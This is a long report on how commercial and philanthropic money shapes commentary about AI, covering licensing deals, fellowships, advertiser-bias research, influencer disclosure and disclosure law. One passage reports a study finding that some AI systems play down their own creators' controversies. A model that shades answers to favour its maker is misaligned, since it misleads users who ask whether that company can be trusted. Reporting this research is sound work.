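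Many publishers have financial ties that give them opposing incentives. The New York Times has sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and licenses its articles to Amazon. The lawsuit gives it a financial reason to portray OpenAI as taking other people's work, while the licensing contract gives it a reason to be kinder to Amazon. News Corp has also sued one AI company, Perplexity, and sold a licence to another. A study that sorted publishers only by whether they had a licensing deal would miss the incentives that lawsuits create.

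#### The Atlantic's chief executive

Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, also presents a podcast called *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*. The podcast has caused friction at the top of the magazine, according to *CEO's podcast sparks tensions atop The Atlantic* (Tani, 2026).

The Atlantic has a deal with OpenAI. *The Atlantic's CEO on AI, Billionaire Owners, and Moonlighting as a Creator*, a September 2026 interview on Channels with Peter Kafka, covers the results of that deal and why Thompson, the magazine's CEO, makes his own sponsored videos and podcasts. News organisations traditionally separate the people who sell things from the people who comment on the news. Thompson does both in his work on AI, while OpenAI is a commercial partner of his magazine.

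That is a conflict of interest whatever he says on the podcast, but it is not evidence that anyone softened the magazine's journalism. The Atlantic is also profitable and has 1.6 million subscribers, so it is better able to resist pressure than most publishers, and much better able than a newsroom that needed OpenAI's money to pay its staff.

### Fellowships from critics of AI

People who worry about AI risk also pay for journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which launched in 2022, places early-career reporters in newsrooms for several months. Its funders include Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute, both of which also support video creators. Time has had four Tarbell fellows, and others have worked at Bloomberg, The Verge, the Los Angeles Times and The Information, according to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025).

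The arrangement became controversial in autumn 2025, when NBC News reported that OpenAI had quietly sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. OpenAI complained privately to NBC that Tarbell had paid the reporter. The story also mentioned one of Tarbell's funders, the Future of Life Institute. NBC then added a disclosure without drawing attention to it.

OpenAI had a good point about disclosure. Readers of a story about a company's treatment of its critics would want to know that one of those critics helped to pay for the reporter's work, even if the money passed through another organisation. Tofel later advised newsrooms to disclose OpenAI's own grants in the same way, by naming the company as well as the intermediary. But a missing disclosure does not make a story wrong, and Tani reports that OpenAI's complaint was about the funding, not the reporting.

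Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that the organisation never directs coverage, assignments or angles. He accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. Coefficient Giving's communications director, Naina Bajekal, said the foundation had no involvement in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and The Verge's parent company said the newsrooms' own editors supervise the fellows, though none would speak on the record.

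Outside critics say that newsrooms are accepting free labour and favouring one ideology in return. As some evidence against this, Tani notes that Tarbell fellows have written positive stories about AI and critical ones about both Anthropic and OpenAI. He still advises editors to think twice before taking reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. His employer, Semafor, had a fellow but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

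Tarbell could influence coverage even if every story is fair and nobody interferes. A newsroom with an extra reporter on AI will publish more about AI, including more investigations of AI companies. The additional stories would help set the agenda, and readers could not detect this influence by checking any single article for bias.

#### Larger grants

In October 2026 Tarbell announced that it would spend $10 million on journalism by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). That is 25 times the roughly $400,000 it had committed over the previous four years (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). Earlier grants ranged from $1,000 to $20,000, while most of the new ones will be between $50,000 and $500,000. The new money can pay for whole reporting teams and new media ventures.

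NPR, the American public radio network, is the first beneficiary. It will get $250,000 for a desk that covers AI's connections to politics, money and power. Another $480,000 will go to *Machine Gods*, a podcast that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make with NPR. Tarbell's other priorities include reporting on the leading AI companies and their influence on American politics. A proposal to investigate the political spending of AI-safety donors would fit those priorities less well.

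Crosson says one firewall separates Tarbell's donors from its work and another separates Tarbell from the newsrooms it funds. Tarbell names every donor who gives more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. These firewalls can stop a donor from ordering or blocking a story, but journalists can still guess what the donors would like, especially when the donors' names are public, as they should be.

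Roose and Newton describe their approach as "AI realism". According to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026), they see a debate between sceptics who doubt that language models will ever reach superintelligence and accelerationists who want as much AI as quickly as possible. They think both camps reflect self-interest. They take warnings of catastrophe from employees of AI laboratories seriously, and their second episode features two safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired.

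This account of the debate suits Tarbell's funders, because neither of the camps it describes as self-interested is in the AI-safety movement. But the hosts say they have always resisted being "doomer journalists" and object to coverage that leaves people without hope. Both were well-known technology journalists before the grant, and Roose says that Tarbell did not interfere when it worked with Newton's newsletter, Platformer. Any agreement between the hosts and the funders is most likely a selection effect.

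### Comparing the safeguards

| Arrangement | Who picks the journalist | Who edits | Who can end the money | What the audience learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ownership of TBPN | OpenAI bought the show with its hosts | The hosts, under OpenAI's promise | OpenAI | The hosts announced the sale on air; the full terms are private |
| OpenAI's newsroom grants | The newsroom | The newsroom | OpenAI or the intermediary | Depends on the newsroom; Tofel urges it to name OpenAI |
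| Licensing deals | The publisher | The publisher | Either side, when the contract allows | Large deals are public, but readers of a single article may not know of them |
| Tarbell fellowships | Tarbell offers fellows and newsrooms decide whether to take them | The newsroom | Tarbell; the newsroom can also leave | NBC added a disclosure only after OpenAI complained |
| Tarbell's grant for *Machine Gods* | Tarbell chose a show with established hosts | The hosts and NPR | Tarbell | Tarbell asks newsrooms to disclose |

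None of the funders in these arrangements openly claims a right to edit. The arrangements differ more in how much the journalists could lose by offending the funder. TBPN's hosts work for OpenAI and have given up their other main source of income. A Tarbell fellow also depends on one organisation for pay, but works under an editor who does not and who can end the arrangement without losing much, as Semafor did.

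That protection gets weaker as the grants grow. An established newsroom that loses a junior fellow goes on much as before, but a new podcast that loses $480,000 might have to cut episodes or staff, depending on its other funding. The protection is also weaker for Lenfest, because OpenAI is the only funder of the current round. If there were several funders, the others could replace the money if one withdrew over a story.

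## Does money change what commentators say?

Researchers have tested whether advertisers, sponsors and owners get better coverage in several other industries, with mixed results. Personal finance magazines seem to have favoured the investment funds that advertised with them, while film critics did not favour studios owned by their employer's parent company. Few studies have directly tested whether money affects commentary on AI, but comparing these cases helps to predict where it is most likely to.

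### Advertisers

Reuter and Zitzewitz (2005), in *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, examined mutual fund recommendations from 1997 to 2002 in three American magazines (Money, Kiplinger's Personal Finance and SmartMoney) and two newspapers (the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal). Money published a yearly list of 100 recommended funds. In an average year, 83.8% of the fund companies that had spent more than $1 million on advertising in the magazine had at least one fund on the list, compared with 7.2% of those that had not advertised there. Much of that gap exists because heavy advertisers manage more funds and so have more chances to be listed. Of the individual funds, 3.0% of those run by heavy advertisers made the list, compared with 1.3% of those run by non-advertisers.

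The researchers then adjusted for how much each company advertised overall and for things a magazine could reasonably use to rank funds, such as past returns, fees and size. At all three magazines, companies that advertised more in the magazine still got more recommendations from it. An extra $1 million of advertising raised a typical fund's chance of getting onto Money's list from about 0.5% to 0.7%. The researchers estimated that advertising changed eight or nine of the 100 names on the list and more than a fifth of the positive mentions in each of the other two magazines.

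The newspapers showed no such link. Fund companies supplied only 1.1% of advertising revenue at the New York Times and 3.8% at the Wall Street Journal, compared with 15% at Money, 16% at SmartMoney and 28% at Kiplinger's. (The Journal column in the study mostly reported news about funds instead of recommending them, so it is a weaker comparison.)

Companies may prefer to advertise in magazines whose readers already like their funds. But readers' interest should lead to more criticism of those funds as well as more praise, and advertising increased praise more than criticism. Companies that began advertising in Money in the six months before the list came out were also more likely to appear on it. The evidence on companies that stopped advertising was weak. Reuter and Zitzewitz think influence is the most likely explanation, though they can't rule out the other explanations.

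They also describe Reuter's earlier study of Wine Spectator, which found that the magazine rated its advertisers' wines slightly higher than other wines, after adjusting for the scores in a rival magazine that takes no advertising. About half of the difference was associated with selective retasting of advertisers' wines. Retasting can raise a score without anyone knowingly writing something false.

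Playing down a product's dangers is a closer parallel to biased commentary on AI risk than giving a product generous ratings. In *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, Beattie and colleagues (2021) studied American newspapers' coverage of car safety recalls between 2000 and 2014. They found that newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised in them more regularly over the previous two years. Readers want more coverage of recalls than car makers do, so a newspaper that plays down a recall is not simply giving its readers what they want.

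### Research sponsors

The largest body of evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combines 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies with and without industry funding. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked. If 50 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 industry-funded ones would.

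Sponsored studies were 1.34 times as likely as other studies to reach conclusions that favoured the product, although Cochrane rates the evidence for this as low quality. Their conclusions also agreed with their own results less often, so some of the bias seems to enter when researchers describe what they found.

Standard checks of research methods did not explain the difference, since sponsored studies did no worse on most of them and did better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment). The checks may miss earlier decisions, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative. Companies also have more reason to pay for trials they expect to succeed, which could explain part of the difference. Similarly, an AI company could commission a sound safety test and still get a flattering result by choosing which danger to test for.

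### Film critics

DellaVigna and Hermle (2017), in *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?*, looked at two conglomerates that owned both film studios and news outlets. News Corp owned 20th Century Fox and the Wall Street Journal, and Time Warner owned Warner Bros. and Time magazine. News Corp's outlets gave Fox films higher ratings than films from other studios.

That could be bias, or those critics might just like the kind of film Fox makes. To separate the two, the researchers used individual ratings from online platforms to match each film with similar ones. The apparent favouritism then disappeared. The results were precise enough to rule out a bias as small as one extra star per thirteen films, on a four-star scale. The researchers also found no sign that outlets avoided reviewing their sister studio's bad films.

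An earlier version of the research, by DellaVigna and Alec Kennedy, came to a different conclusion. Good Authority, a political science site, quoted it as finding that film reviewers are "mildly biased". Even a reasonable comparison can produce false evidence of influence if it doesn't properly account for taste.

### Why the results differ

Dependence on the money is one plausible explanation, because the magazines that relied on fund advertising showed bias and the newspapers that did not showed none. But the film critics who worked for the same conglomerates as the studios were about as dependent as commentators can be, and they showed no bias either. Sponsors may not always have a good reason to use the power that dependence gives them.

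One explanation DellaVigna and Hermle offer is that biased film reviews earn the owner little. A mention in the financial press can be worth much more. Reuter and Zitzewitz found that a single positive mention was associated with 7% to 15% growth in a fund's assets over the following year, or $70 million to $150 million for a $1 billion fund.

Readers can also check some judgements more easily than others. A filmgoer who follows a critic's advice knows within about two hours whether it was good, but a saver may wait years to find out whether a fund was a good choice, and even then the result may be luck. In this case the bias did savers little harm, because the advertisers' funds earned about as much as the funds they displaced, but that also left readers with almost nothing to notice. A newspaper reader is even less likely to notice that a recall story never appeared.

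DellaVigna and Hermle also offer reputation as an explanation. A critic signs hundreds of reviews and takes that record to the next job, while a list of recommended funds mainly affects the magazine's reputation. But magazines have reputations to protect too, and editors at all three finance magazines had publicly denied that advertisers had any influence. These studies differ in too many ways to show how much each condition matters, so they are more useful for making predictions about AI than for proving them.

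### What this predicts for AI commentary

The largest licensing deals may not cause the most bias. News Corp's deal with OpenAI, which runs for five years according to *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025), brings in about $50 million a year, but the company's total revenue is in the billions. Dotdash Meredith, a magazine publisher, gets at least $16 million a year. Le Monde, unusually, shares 25% of its AI licensing revenue with its journalists, which gives them a personal interest in the deals, however small the sums are for the newspaper.

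TBPN depends much more on OpenAI than these publishers do, and a local newsroom that pays a reporter with a grant from the company might too. MediaJustice expects the pressure to be greatest on outlets that serve communities of color, because their margins are thinner and they have fewer other sources of income. That prediction fits the results from the finance magazines. The same reasoning applies to an animation studio or a new podcast that gets much of its budget from people who fear AI.

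Some claims in AI commentary are much easier to check than others. Anyone can test in an afternoon whether a chatbot summarises contracts accurately, so a reviewer who praises a bad one will soon annoy people. But readers can't yet check whether AI will take most office jobs by 2035 or escape human control, so commentators can exaggerate or dismiss these risks for a long time before anyone proves them wrong.

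AI companies also have much more to gain from commentary on regulation than a studio has from one favorable review. A law that delayed a new model by six months could cost its developer more than any influencer campaign would. The people who fund warnings about AI think even more is at stake.

Concern for reputation restrains a well-known podcaster's bias only if the audience minds being misled. Listeners who are already sure that AI is harmless, or that it will kill everyone, may reward a host for agreeing with them. A lifestyle creator who reads a sponsor's lines about China risks little, because her followers did not come to her for forecasts.

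### An invented example of a before-and-after comparison

Suppose ten newspapers sign licensing deals with AI companies and ten others do not. Researchers calculate what share of each group's stories about AI companies were critical in the year before the deals and in the year after. All the numbers here are invented.

| Newspapers | Critical stories before | Critical stories after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
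| With a deal | 30% | 33% | +3 points |
| Without a deal | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| Gap | 10 points | 17 points | +7 points |

Of the 17-point gap in the second year, 10 points were there before any newspaper signed a deal. Those 10 points are a selection effect, because the newspapers that made deals with AI companies were already easier on them. Looking only at the second year would therefore overstate the effect of the money.

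Looking only at the newspapers with deals would lead to the opposite mistake of concluding that the money had not softened their coverage, since their critical share rose from 30% to 33%. The other newspapers' critical share rose by 10 points over the same year, perhaps because AI companies had behaved worse. Without the deals, the first group's share might have risen by 10 points too, to 40%.

The estimated effect of the deals is the change in the first group minus the change in the second:

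(33 − 30) − (50 − 40) = −7 percentage points

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. If selection alone explained the gap, the newspapers with deals would have gone from 30% to 40%. The gap would have stayed at 10 points, and the estimated effect would have been zero.

The estimate needs a lot of data. With 500 stories in each of the four groups, the margin of error from chance alone is about 8 points either way, so the true effect could be zero. With 2,000 in each, the margin falls to about 4 points. The real margin is larger, because stories from the same newspaper share editors and reporters and so are not fully independent.

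The method also assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had signed. That would be wrong if, for example, some newspapers had hired editors who were keen on AI, and those editors signed the deals and softened the coverage. Researchers can check whether the gap was already growing in the years before the deals. They can also compare stories about the company that pays the newspaper with stories about its rivals. General enthusiasm for AI should affect both, while a wish to please the paying company should mostly affect stories about that company.

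### Newspapers that changed owners

In *Changing Owners, Changing Content*, Archer and Clinton (2017) used this method to study Rupert Murdoch's purchase of the Wall Street Journal in August 2007. Their team coded every weekday front-page story and editorial in the Journal and the New York Times for 2007 and 2008, along with three months of 2004. Political stories rose from 29.9% to 47.1% of the Journal's front page after the sale, and from 59.8% to 66.6% of the Times's. The Journal's increase was 10.5 percentage points larger. The share of editorials about politics did not change at either paper.

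The 2008 election complicates this result, because the Journal may move closer to the Times when there is an election. In the months Archer and Clinton coded from 2004, also an election year, the gap between the two papers was 21.4 points, close to the 19.5 points after the sale. They argue that the election cannot explain the whole change, and they found similar patterns when they compared the Journal with USA Today and the Washington Post. They measured how much politics the Journal covered, not whether its coverage favoured Murdoch's interests.

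Jeff Bezos's purchase of the Washington Post in 2013 is a closer parallel to AI, since the newspaper regularly reports on his company, Amazon. *The Bezos-Gate* (Weitz, Johren and colleagues, 2019) compared the Post's coverage of Amazon before and after the purchase with that in the New York Times and the Guardian. The Post's tone became less positive, contrary to what a critic of the purchase would have predicted, though the researchers warn that their data were limited.

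*Does the Billionaire Model Work?*, a study from Hong Kong Baptist University, compared 203 Washington Post articles about Amazon with 281 from the New York Times, all from 2012 to 2015. The emotional tone was similar in both papers, but the Times wrote more about Amazon's finances, and the Post rarely mentioned Amazon's competitors. The software used to measure tone was designed for tweets and would not detect a business story that the Post had decided not to pursue.

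One Washington Post employee told Columbia Journalism Review that they did "less critical thinking about Amazon" than about Facebook, Google or Walmart, out of gratitude for a job that wouldn't exist without Bezos. The magazine found no evidence that the Post had slanted its story about Amazon and the postal service. Such admissions are rare, and we can't tell from one person's account how common the habit is.

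Surveys of journalists suggest that ownership pressure extends beyond a few newsrooms. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) finds that, across 54 countries, journalists report more of it where a few owners dominate online news, even after adjusting for wealth, internet access and population. But journalists can resist this pressure, so it does not necessarily change what they write.

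### The missing studies of AI coverage

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether an outlet's coverage of AI changed after it signed a licensing deal with an AI company or was bought by one. The large studies by Allaham and colleagues and by Piper and Pearman sort the news by other factors, such as country or industry. Both include articles published after News Corp signed with OpenAI in May 2024, so researchers could add the dates of deals to data like these, but they would first need to fill the gaps left by paywalls.

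There are enough deals for a proper test. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports about 280 licensing agreements between AI companies and owners of creative work by April 2026, though many of the owners are not news publishers. The deals began at different times, which makes it easier to separate their effects from those of a scandal or a new model, since such an event would come before some deals and after others.

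Finding comparable newspapers without deals would be harder. An expert interviewed in the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies, publishers have been picking one of two options* says OpenAI seems to sign with one publisher per country, usually the largest. The newspapers left for comparison are therefore usually smaller, and some are suing AI companies. If coverage in the suing newspapers became harsher during their lawsuits, newspapers with deals would look soft by comparison even if their own coverage had not changed. Newspapers that hope to sign next year might also soften their coverage in advance, which would hide a real effect.

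The study of car recalls suggests a way to measure whether outlets underreport bad news about their funders. Researchers could list every serious incident at an AI company, such as the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July, and record which outlets reported each one and how prominently. They could test outlets funded by AI-safety groups in the same way, using incidents that embarrassed those groups.

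One direct test exists, but its commentators are chatbots. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) uses negative news stories about seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and reports that some AI systems play down their own creators' controversies more than other companies'. A chatbot has no salary or contract to lose, so the result doesn't show how journalists respond to money. It does matter to people who ask a chatbot whether its maker can be trusted.

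## How often are commercial ties disclosed, and does disclosure help?

Disclosure is the usual remedy for commercial ties, but it works only if the commentator discloses the tie and the audience notices it, understands it, and adjusts for it by the right amount. Most of the evidence on these steps comes from product marketing, where disclosure rules are stricter than they are for opinions about AI policy.

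### Affiliate links on YouTube and Pinterest

Affiliate links are the easiest ties to count, because the web address shows that someone earns a commission. Mathur, Narayanan and Chetty (2018), in *Endorsements on Social Media*, collected 515,999 YouTube videos and 2,140,462 Pinterest pins (images that people save with a link) in August and September 2017. They sampled videos roughly at random by generating five-character strings and searching for videos whose IDs began with them. They then followed the links in the descriptions and found 57 address patterns that indicate a commission, used by 33 affiliate marketing companies.

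Fewer than 1% of the videos and pins had an affiliate link. Among those that did, 10.49% of the videos and 7.03% of the pins disclosed it.

The method missed rare link patterns and discount codes, and it detected only disclosures written in English in the video description. The researchers also checked 20 affiliate videos for disclosures in the video itself and found none, but the sample was very small. If a tenth of affiliate videos had a spoken disclosure, a sample of 20 would contain none about 12% of the time. The true disclosure rate on YouTube could therefore have been nearer 20% than 10%, which is still low.

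Sun, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Trust to Transactions*, studied two million YouTube videos from 2015 to 2024 and found disclosures far more often. Their software followed links and recorded the websites each one passed through, which let it detect affiliate links behind shortened addresses. Of nearly 140,000 English-language videos with affiliate links, 45.5% had some kind of disclosure. Only 12.2% clearly met the standard of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), by saying plainly that the creator earned money and which links were involved.

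In Sun and colleagues' own comparison over time, the share of clearly compliant videos rose from 5.5% before 2018 to 14.5% afterwards. This is a more reliable measure of the change than the more than fourfold difference between studies, because Sun and colleagues took most of their videos from Reddit links and used different methods to find both the affiliate links and the disclosures.

AI commentary falls into two YouTube categories at opposite ends of the range for compliance. In science and technology, 20.3% of affiliate videos clearly complied, the highest share of any category, compared with 3.6% in news and politics. Channels with more than a million subscribers complied less often than smaller ones. Like the earlier study, this one did not count spoken disclosures, so it may understate some creators' compliance. But the software always opened the full description, which many viewers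 never do.

### Hidden sponsorship on Twitter

When a creator is paid a flat fee, the post may contain no link that shows it was sponsored. In *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?*, Ershov, He and Seiler (2025) therefore tried to identify paid posts by their language. They collected more than 100 million Twitter posts from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned any of 268 brands. Only 773,393 carried a disclosure such as #ad.

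The researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort text, on two sets of posts. Posts in the first set included a disclosure and tended to use phrases such as "use code" and "chance win". Posts in the second set were probably unpaid, because they included common conversational phrases such as "laugh out loud" and none of the most common commercial ones. The researchers deleted all these phrases before training, so the program had to learn from the rest of the wording.

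The classifier labelled 24% of the remaining posts as sponsored. It also made mistakes, and the researchers could measure how often by testing it on posts they had set aside. It correctly recognised 91.8% of the unpaid posts, but it also labelled 10.8% of the sponsored ones as unpaid. If *u* is the true share of unpaid posts, the share that the classifier calls unpaid should be:

0.918*u* + 0.108(1 − *u*) = 0.76

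Solving this gives a *u* of about 80%, so about 20% of the posts were sponsored. After adding back the posts they had treated as unpaid for training, the researchers estimated that 18.8% of all posts without a disclosure, or 18.97 million, were sponsored. Another 773,393 sponsored posts had a disclosure, so by this estimate 96% of sponsored posts were undisclosed.

The correction for the classifier's mistakes is the weakest part of the estimate. The researchers measured the error rate on unusually chatty posts, and ordinary unpaid posts may be harder to classify. A fan's post telling friends that a limited edition has gone on sale can read much like an advertisement. If the classifier mislabels such posts more often than it did in the test, 96% is too high.

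The researchers therefore trained another classifier to be more conservative about labeling posts as sponsored. Using it, they estimated the undisclosed share at 82%, which they treat as a lower bound. The bound assumes that hidden advertisements sound no more commercial than disclosed ones, which they could not test. But the main conclusion would hold even if only 1% of the posts without a disclosure were paid for, because those posts would still outnumber the disclosed ones.

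The 18.8% estimate has some outside support. A 2020 study by Zarei and colleagues, cited in *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (2026), estimated that 17.7% of influencers' posts without a declaration were sponsored. The two studies covered different posts, so the match may be partly luck. Ershov and colleagues also cite lower rates of nondisclosure from other settings. Among German Instagram influencers, who face strict rules, 40% to 60% of sponsored posts were undisclosed.

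So few sponsored posts are labeled that a missing label gives readers barely any more reason to trust a post. By the main estimate, 19.4% of all posts about these brands were sponsored, compared with 18.8% of those without a label.

Readers also cannot easily tell for themselves which posts are sponsored. Ershov and colleagues showed active Twitter users sponsored posts with the disclosure removed, and 34% of the users failed to identify the posts as sponsored.

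### An undercover offer to TikTok influencers

Both methods detect selling, so they would miss a paid opinion about AI regulation that promotes no product. In October 2026 NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings of news sources, tested political influencers by offering them money to hide a payment.

Tech Times UK's *Twenty-one TikTok Influencers Showed Interest in Offers to Hide Political Ad Payments* (2026) describes a test in which NewsGuard invented a consultancy called R&H Strategies and emailed 60 American political influencers. It offered each between $750 and $2,000 for a one-minute TikTok video supporting a congressional candidate. NewsGuard matched the campaign to each influencer's politics and asked them not to disclose that the video was paid content, so that it would feel "organic".

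| Stage | Number of influencers | Share of the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Received the offer | 60 | 100% |
| Expressed interest without objecting to the secrecy | 21 | 35% |
| Confirmed by phone, directly or through a representative, that they would hide the payment | 9 | 15% |
| Questioned the secrecy | 2 | 3% |
| Refused | 5 | 8% |

NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) claims in its headline that 35% "agree" to promote candidates without disclosure. This overstates the result, because many of the 21 counted had only asked to hear more. Nine explicitly confirmed, three of them through talent managers, and one manager later disputed that these conversations amounted to accepting a deal. NewsGuard held only 12 calls, so some of the others might also have confirmed if it had reached them.

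NewsGuard paid nobody and commissioned no videos, so the test measured the influencers' willingness rather than their behaviour. The influencers also shared the candidates' politics, and might have been warier of an unfamiliar cause. Still, only seven people are known to have refused or questioned the condition. One of them, Heather Overstreet, a conservative creator in Missouri, asked the callers whether they knew they were "technically not allowed to do that", and later posted a recording of the call.

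### What the law requires

American rules are clearest when a creator recommends a product. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of material connections* (2025) requires endorsers to disclose clearly and conspicuously any material tie to "the seller of the advertised product", unless the audience would expect it. The FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) adds that online disclosures must be "unavoidable", so a line that viewers can see only after clicking "more" is not enough.

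Enforcement has been light. Ershov and colleagues report that the FTC learns of most cases through complaints and that, by early 2025, it had never fined an influencer. The only brand it had fined over influencer disclosures was Teami, which sells diet tea and skincare. The penalty was $1 million, about what a celebrity charges for four posts.

The FTC's disclosure rules exempt political messages, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026). The Federal Election Commission, which regulates campaign spending, has considered social media rules several times but adopted none. Four states require influencers to disclose paid political posts, but only in state and local races.

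In June 2026 Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill that would require anyone paid by a candidate or political committee to disclose the payment. As the newspaper describes it, the bill would leave a large gap for AI, because a nonprofit that pays for videos about AI policy may be neither.

#### How a ban can discourage disclosure

TikTok forbids paid political content, which gives creators a reason to hide it. California requires disclosure, so a creator who takes a campaign's money there and posts on TikTok cannot comply with both the state's requirement and TikTok's ban. Sander Jennings, who received $22,000 from Katie Porter's campaign for governor, told The New York Times that he and the campaign agreed to disclose the payment in the comments because TikTok removes paid political posts. The newspaper reviewed posts by influencers the campaign had paid and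 found three with no disclosure and seven with the disclosure in a hidden section of the comments.

A platform can detect a label more easily than a secret payment. Linzer and colleagues point out that creators can avoid TikTok's ban by not disclosing payments, so the ban most affects honest creators. The Mozilla Foundation found that TikTok did not actively monitor paid partnerships between influencers and political organisations.

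State laws also have problems. California's political ethics regulator investigated posts that did not disclose that Tom Steyer's campaign for governor had paid for them, then closed the case without fines.

#### European rules

The European Union's political advertising law, Regulation 2024/900, requires political advertisements to be identifiable as such and to name their sponsors (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*). It covers attempts to influence legislation as well as elections, so a group that paid a creator to attack a proposed European AI law would have to be named. American federal rules usually let a similar group stay anonymous.

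A stricter rule does not guarantee compliance. Ershov and colleagues cite a European Commission check of 576 influencers, which found that only 20% systematically disclosed their commercial content. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) describes an audit of about 50 TikTok videos by 15 influencers popular with minors. Some creators wrote "ad" in a hashtag but did not switch on TikTok's label, so their videos were missing from the platform's public library of commercial content. Researchers who relied on the library would have missed these payments, even though viewers might have noticed the hashtag.

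### AI messages that American rules miss

Under US federal rules, viewers may have a right to know who paid for a video about a chatbot but not who paid for a video about the law that governs it. The table applies these rules to common kinds of AI commentary. Some answers are uncertain because the FTC wrote its rules for products.

| Message | Must the creator disclose the tie under federal rules? |
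|---|---|
| A chatbot company pays a creator to recommend its chatbot | Yes |
| A reviewer praises a model after receiving early access | Yes, unless the audience would expect it |
| An industry group pays a creator to praise American AI in general | Unclear, because the video may not recommend any seller's product |
| A nonprofit pays a creator to oppose state AI laws | Usually no |
| A foundation pays for a video on human extinction | Usually no |
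| A super PAC pays a creator to support a candidate | Usually no, though its spending reports may name the creator or a middleman |
| An investor recommends a product from a company they partly own | Yes, unless the audience would expect it |
| The same investor argues against regulating that company | Usually no |

The disclosure gap helps both sides of the debate over AI regulation. *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content* (Bensinger and Thompson, 2026) reports that one campaign in 2026 paid ordinary people to call for tighter regulation of AI. Sponsors can still require disclosure in their contracts, as the Future of Life Institute does. Creators can also label posts themselves, as two did in posts for Build American AI, although they did not name the group.

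Spending reports are a poor substitute for a disclosure label, because a viewer would have to suspect a payment, find the right committee and search its filings. Even then, the creator's name may never appear, because federal campaigns do not have to report what their contractors pay to other firms. One congressional candidate listed a $300 payment to an influencer as "staff salary", though he told The New York Times that the influencer was not an employee.

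### Do people notice and understand disclosures?

Mathur and colleagues tested the disclosures they had found on 1,791 people in two experiments. Each person watched a YouTube video or looked at a Pinterest pin, then saw a screenshot of its description. At random, the description had no disclosure or had one at the top or bottom. The researchers compared three wordings:

- "Affiliate links may be present" (or just "Affiliate link" on Pinterest)
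- "Shop using these links to support the channel" (on YouTube only)
- A full explanation that the creator earns a commission when people buy through the links (on both platforms)

On Pinterest, nearly 75% of people who saw the full explanation thought the creator probably had a relationship with the seller, compared with about 60% of those who saw no disclosure. The short label made no detectable difference.

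For YouTube videos, none of the disclosure wordings had a detectable effect, wherever they appeared. Descriptions of affiliate videos typically run to about 14 lines, compared with one line on Pinterest, so people may have overlooked the disclosure even though the researchers showed them the description. On YouTube itself, many viewers would not have opened it.

The researchers then showed people the disclosure on its own and asked what it meant. They accepted any answer that mentioned a relationship between the creator and the seller or recognised advertising.

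| Wording | Understood it on YouTube | Understood it on Pinterest |
|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | 95% | 95% |
| "Support the channel" | 86% | Not tested |
| "Affiliate link" | 65% | 50% |

Creators who disclosed affiliate links mostly used the short label, which people understood least. In the 2017 sample, 7.02% of affiliate videos had this label and 1.82% had a full explanation. Counting every disclosure as a success therefore overstates how many viewers learn about the commission.

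#### Sponsored articles and automatic banners

Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans ran similar experiments on sponsored articles, which look like a website's ordinary news. According to a summary by Mathur and colleagues, readers recognised the advertising more often when the label was larger, contrasted more strongly in colour, or said "sponsored" rather than "presented by" followed by a company's name. They also recognised it more often when the label was in the middle or at the bottom of the article than when it was at the top. Readers may skip whatever is above a headline because they expect a banner there.

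"Presented by" is a weak disclosure when an AI company funds a podcast or journalism, because a listener could take it to mean that the company donated money to a programme it admired. "Paid for by" would leave less room for that interpretation.

A label that the creator does not have to write may work even better. In a comment to the FTC, Princeton CITP (2020), a group of researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago, described a browser extension that detects affiliate links and puts a banner across the video. In a test with 300 people, 71% of those who saw the banner recognised an advertising relationship, compared with 56% of those who did not see it. Some members of the group had built the extension, so an independent test would be useful.

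### Does disclosure make people less persuaded?

People can understand a commercial tie without changing their own opinions. In the Pinterest experiment, about half of those who saw the full explanation thought the creator moderately or strongly favoured the product, against about three-quarters of those who saw no disclosure. But the two groups' own opinions of the product did not differ.

Other studies have found mixed results. Sun and colleagues review some in which disclosure made audiences more suspicious and others in which it made the influencer more credible. Ershov and colleagues cite research in which influencers who disclosed a sponsor lost trust or followers, and two studies in which disclosure increased engagement for some influencers. The effect may depend on whether the audience already suspected a deal, with disclosure impressing those who did and disappointing those who had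 no idea. If creators expect disclosure to lose them followers, that would also help explain why so few disclose.

The experiment most relevant to AI policy used a chatbot in place of a human commentator. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot behaved the same way for everyone, but each participant saw one of three versions of the page.

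| What participants saw | Average move towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 points |

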